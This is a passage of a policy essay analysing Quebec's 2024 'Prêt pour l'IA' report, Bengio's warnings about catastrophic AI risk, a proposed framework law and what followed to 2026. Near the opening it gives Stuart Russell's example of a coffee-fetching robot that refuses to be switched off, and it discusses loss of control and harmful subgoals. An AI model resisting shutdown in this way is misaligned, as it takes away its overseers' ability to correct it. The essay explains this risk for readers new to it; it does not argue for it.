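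A box illustrates the last point with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his daughter to gold by embracing her. It also gives an example from Stuart Russell, who signed the March letter. A coffee-fetching robot might refuse to let its owner switch it off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. Nobody gave the robot a goal of surviving, but staying on is useful for almost any task. The harmful subgoals in Bengio's essay arise through the same mechanism, which the box explains well for readers new to the idea.

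The box's definition of alignment is less careful. In the main text, alignment means matching the designers' intentions, while in the box it means matching human rights, people's needs and social values. These can conflict, since a system that carries out a murderer's instructions is aligned in the first sense and badly misaligned in the second. Bengio also switches between the two meanings in his essay, though he at least discusses people who intend harm at length. The distinction affects what a government should fund, because better technical methods might make AI obey its designers but would not settle whom it should obey.

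The Council may have had something like this in mind when it argued that computer scientists could not make AI safe by themselves. It wanted psychologists, philosophers, anthropologists and lawyers to help make systems safer from the design stage. In priority recommendation 6, it asked the government to invest significantly in AI research, "especially in the humanities and social sciences", and named safety, effects on society and the conditions for successful adoption as subjects. The recommendation also reflects the research group's comments at its workshop about the shortage of money for the social sciences.

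Safety was therefore one of several subjects in a general recommendation about research, and the Council set aside no amount or share for it. The government could have funded work on loss of control under this recommendation, but it could also have fully met it by funding studies of biased hiring software. Recommendation 7, on support for companies, also mentions safety, mainly as a market for Quebec firms that could sell tools to test and certify AI.

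### A "CERN" for AI

In recommendation 8, the Council asks Quebec to increase the computing power available to its AI sector and to support an international research organisation with a branch in Quebec, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy give two main reasons. The first is that researchers and regulators need powerful computers to test large companies' systems, find flaws such as bias and protect the systems against attack. The second is that an organisation free from commercial pressure could build ambitious AI for purposes such as health and education.

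Bengio would probably have welcomed both, since in his essay he blames careless design on competition for profit and market share. But he also wanted to keep the most powerful systems from acting autonomously and to slow down the riskiest research. The Council's organisation would build large systems of its own, and the recommendation and its explanation in the summary include no limits on what it could build and no request that it prepare defences against a rogue AI. An international centre could do all of this if its founders wrote it into the mandate, but the recommendation is mostly about access to computing power.

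The CERN idea also seems to have come from elsewhere. Participants in the June workshop at Mila had already suggested a shared international computing centre. The two notes that evidently support the idea cite a statement by CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, and an April 2023 article about a call for a CERN-like supercomputer, neither of them by Bengio. The article's headline does mention fighting "Godlike AI" with a benevolent version of it, so someone was making the argument from defence, but the Council did not include it in the recommendation.

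### Present harms and catastrophic ones

Bengio began his essay by acknowledging that some people saw catastrophic risk as a distraction from harms that AI was already causing or would soon cause. Their argument deserves a fair hearing because a government has limited staff and legislative time. If it devotes them to AI systems that do not exist, people harmed by existing ones will wait longer for help. The evidence about present harms is also much better, and legislators can use it to decide what to forbid.

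An annex to *Prêt pour l'IA* shows how large this difference in evidence was. In it, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy list eight kinds of risk, from lost jobs to the digital divide, and support most of them with real cases. In the Netherlands, for example, an algorithm for detecting benefit fraud led the authorities to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families, many of them immigrant or low-income.

Existential risk comes last, in a single paragraph. According to this paragraph, leading scientists such as Bengio fear that a general AI's power, poor alignment and "quest for autonomy" might lead it to wipe out or enslave humanity, and they want governments to invest far more in safety. The main source is a news story about the statement on extinction.

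The evidence in the footnotes is poor, and the paragraph would not have given a sceptical reader a fair idea of Bengio's case. One footnote reports as a real event that an American military drone turned on its human operator in 2022, although the web address of the article it cites includes the words "simulated test". Another describes how researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules and got 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. That is a much better example, but it shows people misusing AI, a danger that the paragraph itself leaves out and that Bengio considered the simplest route to disaster. The report also states, without a source, that AI's environmental effects contribute to existential risk.

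Weak footnotes do not make Bengio wrong. An argument about future systems cannot rest on a record of past disasters, and a government that waited for a disaster might act too late. In his FAQ, Bengio answered the charge that warnings of catastrophic risk distract from other harms by placing them all on a spectrum and saying that all called for investment and oversight. This is convincing for measures that help with both, such as outside testing of powerful models, but less so for a research budget, because money spent on loss of control is not available for studying discrimination.

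The Council devoted far more space to present harms, but it did not reject the warnings of catastrophic risk. It justified a new law mainly by the damage that years of laissez-faire had already done through disinformation, discrimination and surveillance, and it wanted the law to protect people where AI posed a high risk to human rights. It gave work, democracy, culture and the environment a 19-page chapter because it considered them especially important to Quebec's future. This emphasis was sensible for a province with powers over labour, education and culture, though it left the question of the most powerful models largely to others.

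The Council also endorsed Bengio's ideas selectively. None of the priority recommendations takes up his call for a pause, while the summary closes by quoting his more reassuring view that people don't need to choose, because they can have progress in AI together with safety and democratic participation. The Council says this idea should guide Quebec for decades. The quotation comes from an article that Bengio and Daniel Privitera published in *Time* on 8 November 2023, six days after the forum, so the Council must have added it late in the drafting.

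## The proposed law based on the Declaration, and what followed, 2024 to 2026

The Council listed a new law first among its 12 priorities. In recommendation 1, it asked the government to start work immediately on a framework law, a general statute on developing and deploying AI. In recommendation 2, it asked for an authority independent of the executive to apply the law and draft regulations under it. The first page of the governance chapter mistakenly prints recommendation 3, on labour law, as recommendation 1.

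Quebec's rules on human rights, civil liability and privacy already applied to AI, so Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy based their case on gaps in those rules. Someone who suspects that an algorithm has discriminated against them may find it extremely hard to prove, because the system is complex and opaque. The law was also unclear about how to demonstrate such a bias, what compensation should follow, who was responsible when several parties contributed to a system, and what doctors and other professionals owed their clients when they used one.

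### Who the law would cover

The framework law would apply to public bodies, companies and individuals that developed, distributed or used AI systems. The federal AI bill, part of Bill C-27, left out public bodies and individuals. It would therefore not have covered a Quebec ministry that used AI to sort benefit claims. The Council cited this difference in arguing for a separate Quebec law.

The Council also took a constitutional argument from a September 2023 article by the legal scholar Benoît Pelletier. Ottawa can regulate AI under its power over international and interprovincial trade, and Quebec can under its power over property, civil rights and local matters. The Council thought Quebec could go further than federal and international rules as long as it did not contradict them, but it also warned against fragmented rules that would act as trade barriers. These aims are in tension, and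 the Council did not say how far Quebec could go before its rules became a barrier.

The inclusion of individuals is the least explained part of the proposal. The Council presumably did not want to regulate a student who drafts an essay with a chatbot, and its four levels of risk would exempt most such uses of AI. But Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy give no example of a duty that a private person would owe.

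The statute would set out guiding principles, which would also help courts and regulators interpret other laws that apply to AI. Regulations for each sector would add the detail, either by setting minimum criteria for systems or by requiring organisations to identify, assess and reduce risks. Penalties would vary with the size of the company, to deter large technology companies without discouraging people from founding start-ups in Quebec.

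The independent authority would inspect organisations, certify systems, handle complaints and impose administrative penalties. The Council modelled it on the Autorité des marchés financiers, which regulates Quebec's financial sector, and the Office des professions, which oversees the professional orders. Existing regulators would keep their roles. The authority would coordinate their work on AI and help them with inspections and investigations, for example when the privacy commission investigated a company whose system had intruded on people's privacy. The Council left open whether the government should create a new body or give the job to an existing one, and it did not estimate the cost.

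Letting the authority write the rules would take a good deal of power away from elected members. The Council recognized this and wanted the authority to consult the public on every draft regulation. It also suggested that the law provide for periodic reviews of the authority's mandate, and it proposed a permanent forum on AI, inspired by the forum of 18 citizens and 9 experts that advises Quebec's health and welfare commissioner. It suggested that the National Assembly ask an existing committee to study AI or set up an all-party group like the British Parliament's. The Liberals had requested something similar in June 2023, and the government had refused.

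### From a principle to a right

The Council recommended using the Montreal Declaration as the main source for the law's guiding principles. According to Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, participants generally thought that Quebec's rules should draw heavily on the Declaration and give some of its principles legal force. The Council also recommended consulting other texts, including the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which starts from the protections people need rather than the risks of the technology. The Council left the final choice of principles to a wider public discussion.

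The two writers concede in a footnote that people in government and business see the difficulty of applying the Declaration's principles as one of its main weaknesses. This is a serious problem for a text that was to be the basis of a law, because an inspector cannot check whether a company has shown solidarity until someone defines what solidarity requires.

The Council used transparency, which most participants wanted the law to favour, as an example of how to solve this. Under one of the Declaration's clauses on democratic participation, people who use a service with chatbots should easily be able to tell whether they are dealing with a machine. The Council turned this idea into a possible legal right for anyone using a service from a public body or company to be told explicitly when they are interacting with an AI system.

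Under the Declaration, users should be able to find out whether they are talking to a chatbot, while the proposed law would require someone to tell them. If a chatbot answered a customer's message on an insurer's website, for example, the statute would give the customer the right to know that it was a chatbot. A regulation could then require a notice before the first reply, since a line in the terms of use would not be explicit enough. If the insurer gave no notice, the customer could complain to the authority, which could inspect the company and fine it.

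Quebec already had a narrower right. Since September 2023, its privacy legislation has required organisations to tell a person when they use personal information to make a decision about that person exclusively by automated means. This requirement does not cover a chatbot that only answers questions, so the Council's proposal would have gone further than existing law.

The right might still not apply, for example, if a call centre employee reads out an answer that an AI system has found, because the caller is talking to a person. In its chapter on government, the Council proposed a broader right for citizens to know that the state used a particular AI system in a service that concerned them. This would cover public call centres but not private ones.

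### The model code for professionals

The Council pointed to one existing attempt to turn the Declaration into rules. Marco Laverdière and Catherine Régis worked with other researchers and Quebec's professional orders on a model code of conduct for the use of AI. The model code starts from the Declaration's principles and gives examples of amendments to the codes of ethics of the health and human relations orders. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy present it as illustrating the legal work the framework law would need.

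It is a good illustration because the orders' codes have legal force and a professional who breaks one can face discipline, so the hard part of enforcement already exists. But such a code binds a psychologist or nurse who uses an AI system, not the company that built it, so the framework law would have had to create duties for developers almost from scratch. Régis was also a co-lead, so in this case the Council was recommending the work of one of its own advisers.

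### The institutes' reactions

IVADO responded the day after the report came out. In IVADO's *"Prêt pour l'IA" report* (2024), its chief executive, Luc Vinet, called the report "bold" and said that it showed the government's commitment to responsible AI. This was premature, since the government had received the Council's advice but had not yet adopted it. IVADO praised the minister's commitment to regulation in general terms. Its own promises were about other things:

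- more training for workers, managers and the people who train them
- support for Quebec companies that develop or adopt responsible AI
- advice to the government on measuring AI's effects on society
- more AI expertise among researchers and students in the humanities and social sciences
- research in fields such as health and the environment, and on the ethics, governance and safety of AI

Most of this matched work that IVADO already did or wanted to do. IVADO also counted two of the 15 co-leads, Vinet and Régis, as its own. Régis was its director of social innovation and international policy.

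In *Le Québec se positionne à l'égard de l'IA*, a four-page note from March 2024, OBVIA backed a Quebec law on AI, which it thought would give companies legal certainty and set a general direction for regulators in each sector. It worried about small firms, which make up most of Quebec's economy and have few resources for meeting new legal or ethical requirements. Its list of unresolved problems included threats to democracy, disinformation, discrimination and opaque data, but not loss of control.

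OBVIA also advised the state to seek more help from researchers, who could follow developments abroad, help write standards and involve citizens. It suggested that they could also put public servants' fears of AI in perspective. That would have meant more work for OBVIA's own researchers. Neither institute's reaction is an independent review of the report, because both had supplied co-leads.

### The end of the federal bill

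The Council had designed its law to fit alongside a federal one, but the federal bill, C-27, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. In June 2026 Canada still seemed to be at an early stage of regulating AI. L'Écho de Laval ran the headline *Un premier pas positif du gouvernement fédéral vers la réglementation de l'IA* ("A positive first step by the federal government towards regulating AI"), and Droit-inc titled its 2026 article on the new national AI strategy *Une structure sans cadre réglementaire* ("A structure without a regulatory framework").

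The loss of C-27 strengthened the case for a Quebec law, because Quebecers could no longer expect the federal bill to protect them from companies' high-risk systems. But it also made such a law politically harder to pass. Executives in the consultation had wanted rules close to those of Quebec's main partners, and now there was no federal law to match. A province acting alone would have been more open to the complaint that it was driving companies away.

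### AI inside the government

The best evidence that the government followed up on the Council's report concerns the state's own use of AI. On 29 February 2024, less than four weeks after the report was published, the government announced a register of AI in the public sector. The Council had recommended a public register, but the ministry of cybersecurity and digital technology had already begun collecting the information under an earlier plan, so the report may have sped up the register but was not the source of the idea.

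By June 2026, 156 public bodies had declared at least 434 AI projects, according to Jonathan Kelly, an assistant deputy minister at that ministry. He said in *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire*, an August 2026 news agency story in L'Écho de Laval, that the projects included automation, image processing, prediction and help with decisions. This was a large change from January 2024, when the Council wrote that the government had started few concrete projects, partly for lack of money.

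The Council wanted much more than a count of projects. Its public register would have described what each system was for, what it did and what effects it had. For systems that could seriously affect people's lives, the Council also wanted regular evaluations by an independent third party, before and after deployment, with published results. Suppliers could not have used trade secrets to block these evaluations. The total of 434 does not distinguish between a tool that helps officials make decisions about citizens, which might well need such an evaluation, and one that sorts images of road signs, which probably would not.

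Kelly did describe one case of caution. The government shelved the first version of a chatbot planned for its main website, Québec.ca, after a 2024 trial produced too many errors. It decided to use such tools internally first, for example to help call-centre staff find answers faster. Each public body would later decide when to offer a chatbot to citizens. The decision on Québec.ca looks sensible, and the government reached it without a framework law. But leaving the timing to each body is the opposite of the independent supervision in recommendation 2.

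The Council had also asked for a programme called "AI for Quebec", with at least C$100 million to C$120 million a year for public-sector projects. It reached this figure by scaling American federal spending on AI contracts in 2022 to Quebec's population, which is a crude method. The growth in projects is consistent with more funding but does not show that the government created the programme.

### The unfinished recommendations

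It is unclear whether the government ever tabled a framework law, without which the independent authority would have had nothing to enforce. Quebec had no specific law on AI in March 2024, as OBVIA noted, and there is no firm evidence that it has adopted one since. Any bill that had not passed would have lapsed before the October 2026 election, and the new government would have had to reintroduce it.

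It is also unclear whether the government formed the transitional steering committee proposed in recommendation 12. The Council wanted the committee in place within three months to decide who would carry out each recommendation and by when. This was the only priority with a fixed deadline in the report's summary. The others included a review of labour law, AI in school programmes, training for instructors, a national data strategy and a bank of cultural data in French and Indigenous languages. For these, the Council used phrases such as "quickly" or set no deadline, so it is hard to say when the government had failed to act.

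The clearest new funding for safety research and computing came from the federal government, which in April 2024 announced C$2 billion for computing power and C$50 million for a Canadian AI safety institute. This funding met some of the needs behind recommendations 6 and 8, but it was federal policy and did not create the international, CERN-style laboratory that the Council had in mind.

Bengio's later work is relevant to both recommendations. He chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI that some 30 countries backed after the Bletchley summit. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The report covers the foundation models for which the Council had suggested special rules, and would give a Quebec regulator far better evidence on catastrophic risk than *Prêt pour l'IA* did. However, it leaves the choice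 of policy to governments, so it does not supply the details missing from the Council's proposal.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that understands and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. Its work is close to the research he had called for in his 2023 essay. Like the Council's laboratory, LawZero is free of commercial pressure, but it is much smaller, began with private donations, and is not run by a group of governments. Bengio stepped down as Mila's scientific director the same year and stayed on as an adviser. Hugo Larochelle, one of the consultation's respondents, took over in September.

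### The Council and the new government

The Council survived, and the government acted on some of its other advice. In April 2024 the Council published a report with 13 recommendations on public support for companies' research and development. The government drew on them to create a refundable tax credit that replaced eight existing measures, according to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Rapport d'impact 2021-2026* (2026). The finance ministry had supplied data, observed the work and received the recommendations directly. A tax credit is also much easier to adopt than a law that creates a regulator and affects every sector, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ministers judged the AI report.

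The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec said that by 2025 its AI team, led by Anne Nguyen, was presenting Quebec's AI sector abroad and promoting the use of AI. The team still advised the government on AI strategy, but regulation does not appear in the summary of its mission. Luc Sirois still led the Council. *La culture d'innovation, c'est d'avoir le goût de se dépasser*, a 98.5 Montréal radio interview apparently from 1 December 2026, introduces him as Quebec's chief innovator.

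The October 2026 election brought the Parti Québécois to power under Paul St-Pierre Plamondon. Boudreau (2026) reports in *Le PQ démantèle le ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* that within weeks the new government was dismantling the ministry of cybersecurity and digital technology. That ministry had collected the declarations of AI projects, so the inventory will lapse unless another part of the government takes it over.

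The new government's attitude to a framework law is harder to predict. The party wants Quebec to become independent and might like Pelletier's argument that the province should make full use of its own powers over AI. But on 26 November the premier launched a commission to improve the state's performance and simplify administrative rules, announced in the Cabinet du premier ministre's *Lancement de la Commission D'Astous* (2026). The government may therefore be reluctant to set up another regulator, though it could give the job to an existing one, an option the Council had allowed.
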